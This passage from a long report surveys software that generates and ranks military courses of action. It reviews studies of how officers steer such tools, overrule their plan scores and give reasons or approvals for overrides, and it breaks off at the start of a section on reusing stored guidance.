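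Hayes and colleagues tested Weasel on 18 people from the Army and Air Force, 13 with intermediate experience and five experts with at least six years' service. Each worked through three scenarios, and two evaluators graded their sets of enemy COAs from 1 to 10. The intermediates scored significantly higher with Weasel (p = 0.0002). The experts' scores did not change significantly (p = 0.251), but with only five experts the study could easily have missed a real benefit. With Weasel, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly.

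For one scenario, the researchers deliberately chose a case in which Weasel left out enemy plans that covered every approach. Average scores did not fall, but more people left out such plans when using Weasel than when working by hand. Only one person did so by hand, while Hayes and colleagues report three with Weasel in one place and five in another. Three of the five were experts, so experience evidently gave little protection against missing an option that Weasel did not show.

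The experiment mostly measured how seeing Weasel's list affected people. It did not measure whether they chose better constraints, and Hayes and colleagues left open how much the adjustable rules helped.

### Giving advice

An officer often has preferences that should yield if they conflict with the mission. Karen Myers, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, called this kind of input advice. In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers (1996) wanted users to be able to tell a planner how to reach a goal, as well as what the goal was. A hierarchical planner breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches steps that someone can carry out. Advice could restrict the finished plan or the choices the planner made while producing it.

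Myers proved that her algorithm was sound and complete, which generally means that every plan it returns satisfies the advice and that it will find such a plan if one exists. The guarantee covers only the advice as the software has encoded it, which may leave out part of what the officer meant. For example, PASSAT, a later planning system from the same institute, accepted advice such as using no more than three landing zones in a hostage rescue and keeping them all within a mile of the hostages, but a plan could satisfy both conditions with a single landing zone in full view of the guards.

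Advice also has to refer to things the software represents. If the planner doesn't represent what the guards can see, an officer can't ask it for a plan that stays out of sight. Myers (2000) argued in *Domain Metatheories* that planning systems needed an additional layer describing the domain more abstractly, so that users could play a central role throughout planning.

Pieces of advice can conflict. Suppose one is to use no more than three landing zones and another is to keep them all within a mile. The rescue needs room for 12 helicopters, but each of the five zones within a mile holds only three, so the force would need four of them. A field two miles away holds all 12. The planner can follow either piece of advice, but not both.

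In *Planning with Conflicting Advice*, Myers (2000) compares two ways of handling advice that conflicts. With soft enforcement, the planner prefers choices that fit the advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. This is fast, but it may discard more advice than necessary. The alternative is to search through subsets of the advice, enforcing each one strictly, to find those that can be satisfied together. The results improve with time, but ten pieces of advice have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so the planner may not get through them all when time is short.

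In the rescue example, neither method can resolve the conflict, because each workable plan follows one piece of advice and breaks the other. The commander has to choose between a two-mile approach on foot and a fourth landing zone to guard. The tool should report this conflict. A tool that silently drops advice is worse than one that accepts none, because the officer will assume that the plan follows the advice. PASSAT notified the user when a planning step broke their advice and added the problem to a list of outstanding work.

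Conflicts are harder to resolve when the advice comes from different people. Myers and Morley, in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, set out types of conflict and ways for software agents to keep working despite them. In a headquarters, conflicting advice from the operations officer and the logistics officer usually reflects a disagreement the commander ought to hear about, even if the software can find a technical way round it.

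### Templates and playbooks

PASSAT kept a library of templates, which are partly completed plans for familiar tasks. The library covered standard operating procedures and previous cases (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002, *PASSAT*). The user chose a template, and the software inserted the details of the current mission, added the template's tasks to the plan and checked its constraints. A hostage-rescue template might add tasks for scouting the site, landing, securing the building and getting everyone out.

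PASSAT treated templates as guidelines, so users could drop tasks, add others and override constraints. In *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, Myers, Jarvis and colleagues give three reasons for overriding a constraint: the user has newer information, the constraint is too strict for this situation, or the user wants to explore what would happen without it. A tool should record which reason applies, because each calls for a different response. Newer information should be added to the tool's picture of the situation, and a what-if experiment should never reach the order.

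Users could also start with a partial sketch, which PASSAT tried to complete from its templates. If no combination of templates worked, PASSAT identified the problem and suggested repairs for the user to choose from. CADET's developers had deliberately played down this kind of back-and-forth, known as mixed-initiative planning, because it takes time and they thought it was poorly understood. PASSAT gives the user more control at each step, but its developers' account reports no test of whether people planned better with it.

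Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, developed a related interface called Playbook for people supervising several unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a play, as in American football, that is defined for both the operator and the software. An operator with ten seconds might only ask for a play that keeps a bridge under observation, while one with ten minutes might also choose the drone, its route and the time of its first pass. The software checks whether the request is possible and fills in the remaining details.

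The advantage is that operators can steer more or less depending on how much time they have. But a play works only if everyone agrees on what its name means, and a new officer or an allied unit may understand it differently. Templates and plays can also make a force predictable if staffs keep using the same few, and they can add steps to a plan that nobody would have chosen for the current mission. Someone must also write and update the library. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2023) point out in *SPRITE* that staffs record their plans after the fact in PowerPoint, Excel or Word, which planning software cannot readily use. Turning those records into guidance for later plans raises the separate problem of deciding when one situation is similar enough to another.

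### Editing the draft

Editing is the most direct way to steer because the officer changes the plan itself, but it has a weakness when the software next recalculates. In 2000 the Army had eight majors and lieutenant colonels at Fort Leavenworth try a set of tools that included CADET. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports that the officers worked in two groups of four, one planning by hand and the other with the tools, and then swapped.

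The officers wanted the sketch and written statement to update when they changed an entry in the detailed timetable, but the system could not do this. Suppose the brigade's planner delays the artillery by an hour in the timetable, but the sketch still shows it starting 30 minutes before the assault. Anyone who works from the sketch will use the wrong time, and if the planner generates the timetable again, the software may restore the old start time.

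When the user changed a value, PASSAT rechecked every constraint that the change affected. A planner who moved the artillery to a new time would see immediately that it no longer had enough ammunition for the later attack. This is only a partial solution, because the planner also needs a way to mark the new time as a fixed requirement or a suggestion. Without that information, the tool could treat the time incorrectly when it rebuilds the plan.

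The officers edited only 10–15% of the timetable's entries, which Rasch and colleagues interpret as agreement with the rest. But the researchers also report that the officers had trouble understanding the timetable, partly because it was so large and detailed, and people seldom correct entries they can't follow. The low rate of editing might therefore reflect good planning, poor presentation or both, and the experiment can't show which.

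### Instructions in plain language

With a large language model, an officer can steer the options by typing a sentence. Goecks and Waytowich tested this in *COA-GPT* (2024) at the Army Research Laboratory, using two versions of GPT-4, one of which could also read a map image.

The officer gave COA-GPT the mission, the terrain and a list of units on both sides. The researchers had already put instructions and some doctrine into the prompt. The doctrine was fairly thin, naming six forms of manoeuvre, such as a flank attack, along with four offensive and three defensive tasks. The prompt also required each course of action to be feasible, suitable for the mission, acceptable in its risks and different from the others. The model had to order every friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

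COA-GPT could return several courses of action within seconds, each with a name, a short explanation and a drawing. The officer could pick one and ask for changes in plain language, and the model would revise it. The software then played the approved plan in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. In the test scenario, a force of tanks, infantry and aircraft had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side.

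Goecks and Waytowich wrote two rounds of feedback in advance and used the same wording for every plan. In the first round, they told the model to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, they told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and split the other ground forces into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. In the example they show, the model made the first change and kept it when it made the second.

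Each variant of the system generated five COAs, and each COA was run ten times, for 50 simulated runs per variant. The game awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. After the feedback, scores were higher on average and more consistent. The best variant scored 3.4% below a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems.

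Fifty runs is less evidence than it sounds, because the game is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge, and most of the variation therefore came from the five plans. Ten runs of the same plan mainly show what that plan does. All the results also come from one scenario, in which the enemy stayed in fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol.

The difference in friendly losses is more serious than the 3.4% gap. Even with feedback, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other baselines did, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the expert and the other AI systems could redirect units throughout the battle. That is plausible, but the score also obscures the losses, because losing a friendly unit subtracts 10 points and destroying an enemy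 unit adds 10. A plan that loses five more units and destroys five more therefore gets the same total, though few commanders would call the two plans equal.

Scripted feedback is a reasonable way to treat every plan alike, but it tests whether the system follows instructions, not whether commanders steer well. The researchers chose sensible instructions, so a system that followed them was likely to improve its plans. If they had written two bad instructions, following them would have made the plans worse. A test of steering would let officers who had never seen the scenario write their own feedback, and would include some who had misunderstood the situation. It would show whether the system flagged the mistake and whether the officers noticed that the plan had become worse.

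The scripted instructions were also unusually precise, naming units, a bridge and even the command to use. A commander is more likely to say "keep losses low and don't get stuck at the river", and the model then has to decide what counts as low and how much speed to give up. It could rewrite the explanation to mention low losses but leave the orders almost unchanged. An officer who reads only the explanation would miss this, so the tool should mark which units' orders changed after each instruction and show when an instruction had no effect.

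### Drawing on a shared map

The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at several levels of command could now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, called communicating intent to machines across a scattered team a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory worked with the company Hyssos Tech on the drawing interface. It can swap parts of the system, including the AI components, without rebuilding it.

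The laboratory published its account on 24 July, before the exercise ended, and included no results. The 2024 scores are weak evidence about the new version, since both the interface and the model behind it may have changed.

Drawing suits the task of steering a planning tool, because a planner can sketch a curved route past a hill much faster than they can describe it in words. But the meaning of an arrow is often unclear. It could show an exact route, a general direction or the boundary of where a unit may go. If a planner indicates a general direction with an arrow that clips the edge of a town, the tool might treat the arrow as an exact route and send tanks through the town.

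The officers at Fort Leavenworth prevented this by pressing an on-screen button before drawing, which told the sketching tool what the line would represent. They learned the whole system in four hours, and Rasch and colleagues credit the interface with keeping training short. Current models may be able to infer a line's meaning from the drawing and the conversation around it, but they can be wrong, so the tool should state its interpretation ("route for 2nd Battalion, may vary by 500 metres") before it builds a plan.

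A shared map also lets two leaders give conflicting guidance for the same plan. The division commander might draw the main attack in the south while a brigade commander reserves that ground for supplies. The software could follow the most recent drawing, the senior officer's drawing, or a combination of both drawings. Combining them may produce a plan neither commander wanted, so the tool should show the conflict and who drew each part.

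### Who should propose first

The steering described so far depends on the officer having something to tell the tool. An officer who sees the tool's plan before thinking about the problem may only make adjustments within that plan, for example by moving a crossing 500 metres when it should be on another stretch of river.

The best-known experiments on steering the options a system generates come from aviation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy studied 30 airline pilots who used software that could suggest flight plans. A report with almost the same title, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), the same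 three researchers call a system brittle when it fails in situations its designers did not anticipate.

Hayes and colleagues summarise the 1997 findings. The software improved people's flight plans on average, but some people did worse with it when it proposed a route that saved fuel but took risks a human planner would consider unnecessary. People seemed less affected if they had explored the problem themselves before they saw the software's answer.

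This supports letting the person consider the options before seeing the system's suggestions. Someone who has already looked at the weather and considered a longer route has a reason to question a short route between two storms, while someone who sees the short route first may spend their time checking its fuel requirements and never look for another. A similar mistake appears to have been made by the War College players who asked Donovan for a plan at once and were slow to notice that the plan ignored resource limits.

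Hayes and colleagues looked for the same effect with Weasel and did not find it. Two of the three methods in their experiment had people work by hand before they saw Weasel's list, so about two-thirds of the participants would have produced their own answers first. Of the five people who repeated Weasel's omission, four had worked in that order. That is close to two-thirds, and with so few cases, the result doesn't favour either order.

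The two tools also failed in different ways. The flight planner proposed a bad route, which a person could examine and reject. Weasel left something out of a list, and a person who had missed the same thing had no reason to look for it. Working alone before using the software helps only if the person thinks of what the software misses.

There is also a good case for letting the software draft first. While designing Weasel, Hayes and colleagues watched experienced analysts overlook relevant enemy plans and hold on to assumptions after the situation had changed. An officer who drafts first can build such an assumption into the sketch, and a tool like CADET will then work out 500 actions around it. Seeing a varied list early could help prevent these errors, and the intermediates in the Weasel experiment clearly gained from the tool's suggestions. A short deadline also favours the software, because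 a rough plan in 20 seconds is better than a good one that comes too late.

Planners can combine the two orders with little extra work. The brigade's planner could spend ten minutes with the map, write down one rough concept and list what would make any plan unacceptable, such as losing the town bridge. The tool would then complete that concept and also generate a few plans that are not based on it but avoid everything on the list. If the tool suggests a crossing the planner had not considered, the planner can judge it against standards set before seeing it. If every plan the tool generates includes something on the list, the planner still has the original concept to work from.

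## Overruling the system's evaluation of a plan

A planner who works out a concept before opening the tool will sometimes find that the tool ranks it second. The planner then has to decide whether to accept the ranking and, if not, how to overrule it. Both decisions depend on how the tool scores plans. For example, a planner who knows about mines on the town bridge can correct the tool if it has an entry for mines, but otherwise has to work around it.

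### Where the score comes from

The simplest evaluators combine a few numbers. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, use this formula by default in COA-Bench, their small public benchmark for software that generates COAs:

q = 0.5e − 0.3c − 0.2r

Here q is the quality of the plan, e its effectiveness, c its cost and r its risk. The formula has no term for time, the state of the town's bridge afterwards or uncertainty in the three inputs. It also lets a good value on one criterion offset a bad value on another, however bad. A plan with perfect effectiveness (1.0), low cost (0.2) and the maximum risk (1.0) scores 0.50 − 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.24, which may well put it at the top of the list, although a commander would probably want to know about the risk first.

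COA-Bench scores the friendly and enemy plans with the same formula and accounts for the enemy only by subtracting the enemy's score from the friendly one. A strong enemy plan therefore lowers the results of two friendly plans by the same amount, even if it would defeat one and have no effect on the other.

Vidra and colleagues ran the benchmark on 50 invented scenarios. When the enemy could pick the best of eight responses instead of having only one, the friendly side's win rate in a simple wargame check fell from 92% to 82%. When the rule for picking the response also counted how well it fitted Army doctrine, the choice changed in 56% of the scenarios. No experts reviewed the plans, so these figures are weak evidence about real battles, but they show how much a ranking can depend on settings that an officer may never see.

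A language model can also evaluate plans. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese research system that plans air strikes and evaluates the plans in two stages. In the first stage, a plan gets 1 to 5 points on each of route smoothness, threat avoidance, resource use, coordination and ability to engage the target. A weighted sum of the points gives a preliminary ranking. The rubric has no item for the purpose of the strike or for harm to civilians, and it scores the plan as written, before an enemy has reacted.

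The second stage simulates the plan against an enemy that predicts where the most important aircraft will go and moves its defences to meet them. The final score is still a weighted sum, and someone has to choose the weights. It rewards success and subtracts points for losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned route.

Huang and colleagues compared the language model's ranking of seven plans with those of human experts and the simulation. The experts agreed with the simulation on five plans and swapped the top two. The language model agreed with the simulation on three. It ranked one plan fourth because the plan read well, even though it involved flying into enemy fire. The simulation and the experts both ranked that plan sixth. If the simulation was right, an officer would have had good reason to distrust the language model's ranking.

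That is a large assumption. Huang and colleagues also report success rates for seven numbered plans against three versions of the simulated enemy. Plan 3 had the highest success rate of the seven (84%) against the version that made no predictions, but the lowest (50%) against a version with a less carefully trained prediction model. The account doesn't make clear whether these are the same seven plans as in the ranking. If they are, the plan that the simulation ranked last had the highest success rate (73%) against the final version of the enemy.

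The simulation uses a flat map, so it leaves out complex terrain, and it doesn't model enemy deception. The friendly side also has to follow its plan exactly, so a plan gets no credit for leaving the pilots good alternatives when something goes wrong.

A Swedish system for ground combat makes different simplifications. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, place up to 16 platoons in 14 areas near the town of Norrtälje. That allows more than 2 × 10¹⁸ placements, so the software searches for good ones and, with ten platoons, simulates about 4,500. When opposing platoons meet, the software takes the losses from tables produced by the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. A platoon drops out when its combat value falls below 30% of the original.

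The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and the enemy follows fixed routes however the battle goes. After each friendly victory, the software tries many possible next moves and scores the placement by the best one it finds, which a real battalion may not find.

Suppose an officer knows that a hill overlooks one of the boxes. The Swedish simulation has no input for hills, so the officer can't add this information. They can only choose a lower-ranked placement, or account for the hill by lowering the combat value of the platoons in that box until the ranking looks right, which would make the combat value inaccurate.

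### Three ways to put plan A first

In the river crossing, let plan A be the northern crossing by the town bridge and plan B the southern crossing by floating bridge. The tool uses COA-Bench's formula with these values:

| | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.13 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.17 |

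The tool recommends B, but the operations officer prefers A.

The officer could correct an input. If a patrol has found an enemy reserve on the southern bank, B's risk might be 0.5. B's score then drops to 0.30 − 0.09 − 0.10 = 0.11, and A comes first. The two plans tie when B's risk is 0.4, so the officer only has to defend the claim that the risk is above 0.4, not the exact figure.

The officer could also change a weight. Plan A is 0.2 better on effectiveness, but 0.2 worse on cost and 0.4 worse on risk. If w is the weight on effectiveness and the other weights stay the same, A's lead over B is:

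0.2w − (0.3 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.2w − 0.14

This is positive when w is above 0.7, so raising the weight from 0.5 to, say, 0.72 puts A first.

Or the officer could just select A and leave the scores alone.

The brigade crosses at the town bridge in all three cases. But the corrected risk is a claim about the southern bank that another patrol can check, while the new weight reflects a view of what matters in this operation, which the commander decides. Choosing the bridge without changing the risk or the weight implies that the model has missed something, but doesn't identify what. The officer may have noticed a danger that the formula leaves out, or may just dislike floating bridges.

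The difference matters when the situation changes. Suppose the enemy reserve leaves the southern bank an hour later. If the officer entered the reserve as a risk, someone can set the risk back to 0.2 and the tool will recommend B again. If the officer instead raised the weight on effectiveness because of the reserve, the tool will keep recommending A after the reserve has left. A bare choice also stays in place until somebody remembers why the officer made it.

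Changing a weight also affects every other plan on the list. A plan C, an all-out assault with an effectiveness of 1.0, a cost of 0.9 and a risk of 0.75, would score only 0.08 at first. If the officer raises the weight on effectiveness to 0.8, C ranks first with 0.38, ahead of A with 0.37 and B with 0.35. A leads the list only while the weight is between 0.7 and 0.75. An officer who adjusts a slider to promote one plan may move a different one to the top, so the tool should show the whole ranking as the slider moves.

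If the tool keeps the three weights adding up to 1, raising the weight on effectiveness lowers the weights on cost and risk, and A and B tie at an effectiveness weight of about 0.58 instead of 0.7. An officer who sees only the effectiveness slider won't know that the tool has also reduced the weight on risk.

### What each override needs from the interface

Officers can also add a veto, which removes a plan regardless of its score, or reject every plan on the list. The five kinds of override need different controls and leave different records.

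| Override | What the interface needs | What the record should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an input | Each input on view with its source and time; immediate recalculation | Old and new values, the evidence, and who entered it |
| Changing a weight | All the weights together; the full ranking before and after | Old and new weights, who approved them, and for which mission |
| Adding a veto | A way to state a rule that the tool can check; a list of the plans it removes | The rule, its purpose, when it ends, and the plans it removed |
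| Choosing a lower-ranked plan | A button to select any plan, with no extra steps for lower ranks | The chosen plan, the tool's first choice and both scores |
| Rejecting the whole set | A "none of these" button; a direct route back to steering | The full list, and what the staff did instead |

A veto suits limits that should hold however effective a plan is. With a veto on any risk above 0.7, the tool would drop plan C and the maximum-risk plan that scored 0.24. A hard constraint would instead stop the generator from producing such plans. Because the tool has already scored the plans that a veto removes, it can show the officer what is lost by removing them. That is a strong reason to use a veto when nobody is sure where the limit should be.

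Rejecting every plan is the override that interface designers can most easily overlook, because one plan on the list always has the highest score. If the tool sends that plan to the order-writing software unless somebody chooses another, the officer cannot reject them all. The record of a rejection also needs to include the full list, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether the generator produced poor plans or the officer missed a good one.

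A bare choice, with no reasons given, is the quickest kind of override, but it records the least information, so a tool that stores overrides for later use has very little to work with. Tools still need to allow it, because an officer may see in a few seconds that a plan is wrong but need half an hour to explain why, and some of the best reasons for an override concern things the tool has no field for.

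Any of these controls may also have no effect. While building COA-Bench, Vidra and colleagues found that a setting for how the scenario was framed did nothing. The software saved the officer-style input with the scenario but generated the same plans. They noticed because a test of the setting showed a change of exactly zero. A buyer can check an override control in a similar way by setting it to an extreme value and seeing whether the ranking changes.

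### Matching Tomahawk missiles to missions

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, ran several experiments on planning with Tomahawk cruise missiles. Her experiments are among the few that let people accept, change or replace a military planning tool's answer under controlled conditions.

One experiment concerned a new version of a missile that operators could redirect in flight. When an unexpected target appeared, the operator had to choose which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed table of data about the missiles. One version required the students to work out the answer from the data, while the other had the same kind of data with icons marking suggested answers. The students first had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a quiz.

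Cummings and Guerlain conclude that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the suggestions created a potential for automation bias. Their design automates the retargeting decision as little as possible. The participants were students working on paper, so the experiment is a reason for caution about suggested answers but can't show how trained operators would behave. Cummings and Guerlain also give an example of why an operator might need to overrule a suggestion. If an intelligence agency expects a second target to appear soon, the operator might hold back the missile that looks best for the first, but the software would not have that information.

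A later experiment took place before launch, when planners match missiles aboard ships and submarines to a set of missions. Cummings and Bruni (2009), in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, compared three interfaces with 20 US Navy personnel:

- The first showed tables of missiles and missions. The planner did the matching, and the software sorted the data and flagged missiles that did not fit a mission.
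- The second added a search function. The planner chose and ranked the criteria, the software found a solution, and the planner could edit it by hand or change the criteria and search again.
- The third was graphical. It offered fewer criteria for the search, and planners could examine a solution only after the software had produced it.

Planners did best with the first two, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.119), and significantly worse with the third. The second interface is the closest to a tool with good overrides, because planners could change both the priorities and the answer, but they did not do clearly better with it than when matching by hand. With the third, planners could run a search but had less to correct it with. Their worse results fit the view that people need access to the data and the criteria to overrule a tool well. The comparison can't prove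 this, because the third interface also replaced the tables with graphics, which the planners may have had trouble reading.

The choice looks less clear when workload also matters. Cummings and Bruni (2010) report that none of three ways of sharing this planning work between people and software was best on every measure, and they recommend weighing the advantages and drawbacks for each case. Planners with plenty of time might prefer matching by hand, while those with 100 missiles to assign before dawn would want the search.

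In another strike-planning experiment, described in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that planners used the automation significantly more under time pressure but did not significantly change their strategies for solving the problem. Planners short of time may therefore ask for more answers without finding a better way to check them.

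### Changing what a scheduler aims for

The most detailed evidence on changing weights comes from an experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) had 30 people each supervise three aircraft, one of them armed, and a boat. Only one participant had served in the military. The vehicles searched an area for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones when the rules allowed it.

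An algorithm assigned the vehicles to tasks. It scored each schedule with an objective function, a formula that plays the same role as the one for plans A and B. The participants could accept a proposed schedule, reject it or ask for particular tasks to go in. Clare and colleagues also divided them into three groups:

- One group could not change the objective function.
- A "radio button" group could give priority to one of five aims at a time: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel.
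- A "checkbox" group could give priority to any combination of the five.

Each aim the operator selected got a weight of 1.0, and each unselected aim got 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which got zero if unselected so that the algorithm would not plan an attack without permission. The designers let operators only turn each aim on or off because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. An officer given a slider set to 0.5, for example, might move it too little.

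Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules of engagement, which state what a force may attack and when, stayed the same. In the other, new instructions arrived every five minutes, progressing from searching without destroying anything to tracking and then to destroying all hostile targets.

Being able to change the weights did not significantly affect overall performance. The three groups covered similar amounts of ground, found and tracked similar numbers of targets, and destroyed similar numbers of hostile ones.

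The checkbox group understood the situation better on some measures. They answered questions about the mission more accurately than the radio button group (p = 0.013), and perhaps than the group with fixed weights (p = 0.057). They were also better than the fixed group at relabelling unknown targets as friendly or hostile when new intelligence came in (p = 0.003). Setting several priorities may have made them think more about the mission's goals. They also gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence, although their overall performance was no better. A buyer who relies on users' opinions of an override control could mistake this confidence for evidence of better plans.

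The radio buttons had mixed effects. The people who used them found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the single most important aim. But they also changed their settings 28 times on average, against 12 for the checkbox group, because every new priority meant dropping the last one. And the only three people who destroyed a target while the rules forbade it were all in this group of ten. If the violations had nothing to do with the interface, all three would fall in that group about 3% of the time:

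(10/30) × (9/29) × (8/28) ≈ 0.03

Three is a small number of people, and Clare and colleagues say inexperience or poor training may explain the violations. They also suggest that the constant switching made mistakes more likely. A planning tool's weight control should therefore let officers state all their priorities at once, and a rule such as "destroy nothing yet" should be a veto that changing the weights cannot lift.

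One member of the checkbox group complained of having to "trick it into doing things". The officer who knows about the hill near Norrtälje could end up doing the same. People who can't find the right control will use another, and the record will then contain a change of priorities that nobody intended.

Clare and colleagues also summarise a smaller experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance using different interfaces. Some interfaces let them change the weights on target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of missiles used. Participants were told to seek high target value in a short time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface with fixed weights, although participants rated the one with the most control highest. In interviews, participants said they had also considered other factors, such as how much risk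 they were willing to take.

This result could mean that changing the weights led people away from good plans, or that it helped them make plans that were better by a standard the experimenters did not measure. For example, a commander who accepts a 20-minute delay to reduce casualties scores worse on speed but may be right to do so. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations only if its designers decide beforehand what counts as a good plan and include everything the participants care about.

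### The case against easy overrides

The strongest objection to unrestricted overrides is that people will use them to reject good advice. Suppose a tool chooses between two plans 100 times and picks the better one 80 times. If an officer overrides 30 of its choices at random, about 24 of those overrides replace the better plan with the worse one and six correct a mistake. To break even, the officer must use 15 of the 30 overrides on the tool's 20 mistakes, catching three-quarters of them. An officer using a more accurate tool would have to be more selective.

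Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020). Managers could override the recommendations of a tool that used sales data. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they increased profits on products whose sales were still growing and reduced them only on mature and declining products.

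A likely explanation is that the tool has little sales history for a new product, so a manager's own knowledge adds more. With a mature product, the tool has years of data and the manager may be reacting to the last few weeks. If that carries over to planning, staff should be most willing to overrule the tool in a new situation, such as the first crossing against an unfamiliar enemy, and slower to overrule its estimate of how long a convoy takes on a road it has used 50 times. The comparison is limited because a retailer sees its profits and can learn from its overrides, while a brigade rarely finds out how the plan it rejected would have gone.

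Evidence from child welfare points the other way. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a computer-generated risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what happened when a technical fault, unknown to the screeners, produced wrong scores for some cases. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

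Overall, the screeners changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is what appropriate reliance should look like, and a system that acted automatically on the scores would have acted on the errors too. The study compared real cases and did not assign the errors at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. It also measured how often screeners departed from the score, which does not show that each departure was good for the child.

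The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. The screeners heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they had evidence besides the score. The managers of growing products probably had such evidence as well. Someone who overrides a tool because they have information it lacks has a good chance of improving the decision. Improvement is less likely when they only weigh the same data differently, because weighing data is what the tool does best.

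For the officer at the river, the patrol's report is evidence of the first kind. A feeling that B's cost should be 0.4 is much weaker evidence if the officer got it from looking at the same spreadsheet the tool used. This doesn't apply in the same way to the weights, because they represent the commander's priorities. Those aren't predictions, so the tool can't set them more accurately than the commander can.

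### Reasons, approval and argument

A designer could require people to give a reason for every override. The next shift could then see why the staff chose plan A and more easily notice when the reason no longer applies. Having to give a reason would also make people pause, which might prevent some of the careless overrides that seem to have cost the retailer money. But typing a reason takes time, and if officers have to choose one from a menu instead, tired officers will learn to click the first item.

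Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes agreement the easier option. An officer with two minutes left and doubts about plan B can approve it with one click, but must write a paragraph to choose plan A instead. It would be fairer to let officers act first and explain later, and to require reasons for some approvals too. Officers could answer a short question about whether their reason concerns a fact, a priority, a limit or something the tool can't represent. Those answers match the kinds of override well enough to direct the officer to the right control.

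The tool can also help officers give reasons more quickly by showing its own assumptions. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* describes a planning system that shows the assumptions behind each part of an objective, which help the planner decide whether to keep that part. With a similar list, the officer at the river could strike out "no enemy reserve on the southern bank" without writing anything.

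Requiring a second person to approve an override adds a clearer delay, and its benefit depends on what that person knows. A supervisor who looks at the same screen may be influenced by the same score. The child-welfare study shows that people can still reject wrong scores when they need approval to do so, but it can't show whether the approval itself improved decisions.

It makes more sense to assign each kind of override to the person responsible for the matter. The intelligence officer should confirm changes to the estimate of enemy strength, and the commander should confirm changes to the weights, because the weights express the commander's intent. Lifting a veto that protects civilians or friendly troops should require a second signature. The commander should be able to choose a lower-ranked plan that breaks no rule without anyone's approval, because the commander answers for the decision.

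Under any override rule, designers must decide what happens if nobody responds. Cummings and Bruni describe the Patriot air-defence system as giving its operator about 15 seconds to veto an attack before it fires. They say three NATO airmen died because operators could not establish in that time that the targets were friendly. A planning tool seldom has to act in seconds, so it should leave a plan unapproved until someone decides, since silence may only mean that the staff are busy.

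Some designers would also let the tool present objections to an override. This could be useful when the officer has overlooked a fact in the tool's data, such as a fuel shortage that makes plan A impossible after noon. The most helpful reply to the officer at the river would be "Plan A comes first if B's risk is above 0.4 or the weight on effectiveness is above 0.7." The officer can then see what they would have to believe to put plan A first, and decide whether they believe it. This reply also makes cheating easier, because an officer who just wants plan A would know to enter a risk of 0.41 for B, which is another reason to ask for the source of a corrected input.

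An open-ended argument with a language model is riskier. The model can fluently defend plan B even when it has no information about the reserve on the southern bank, and unlike the officer, it does not get tired. Pilots seem to like software that takes part in a decision and then leaves the action to them. In *Human Automation Teaming*, 12 airline pilots used such an aid in a simulator to choose where to divert a flight. They reported easier decisions and less work, but this does not establish that they chose better airports.

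One objection per override is a reasonable limit, and the tool should raise it before the decision takes effect. The objection should name a fact or a calculation that the officer can check, and the officer should be able to dismiss it with one action. If the tool has no new information, it should carry out the override without comment.

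## Recording operator guidance and reusing it in similar situations

An officer who overrules a planning tool often knows something that the next staff will also need. Storing the override can pass that knowledge on, but only if the tool can identify which later situations are similar enough for it to apply.

### The case for storing guidance

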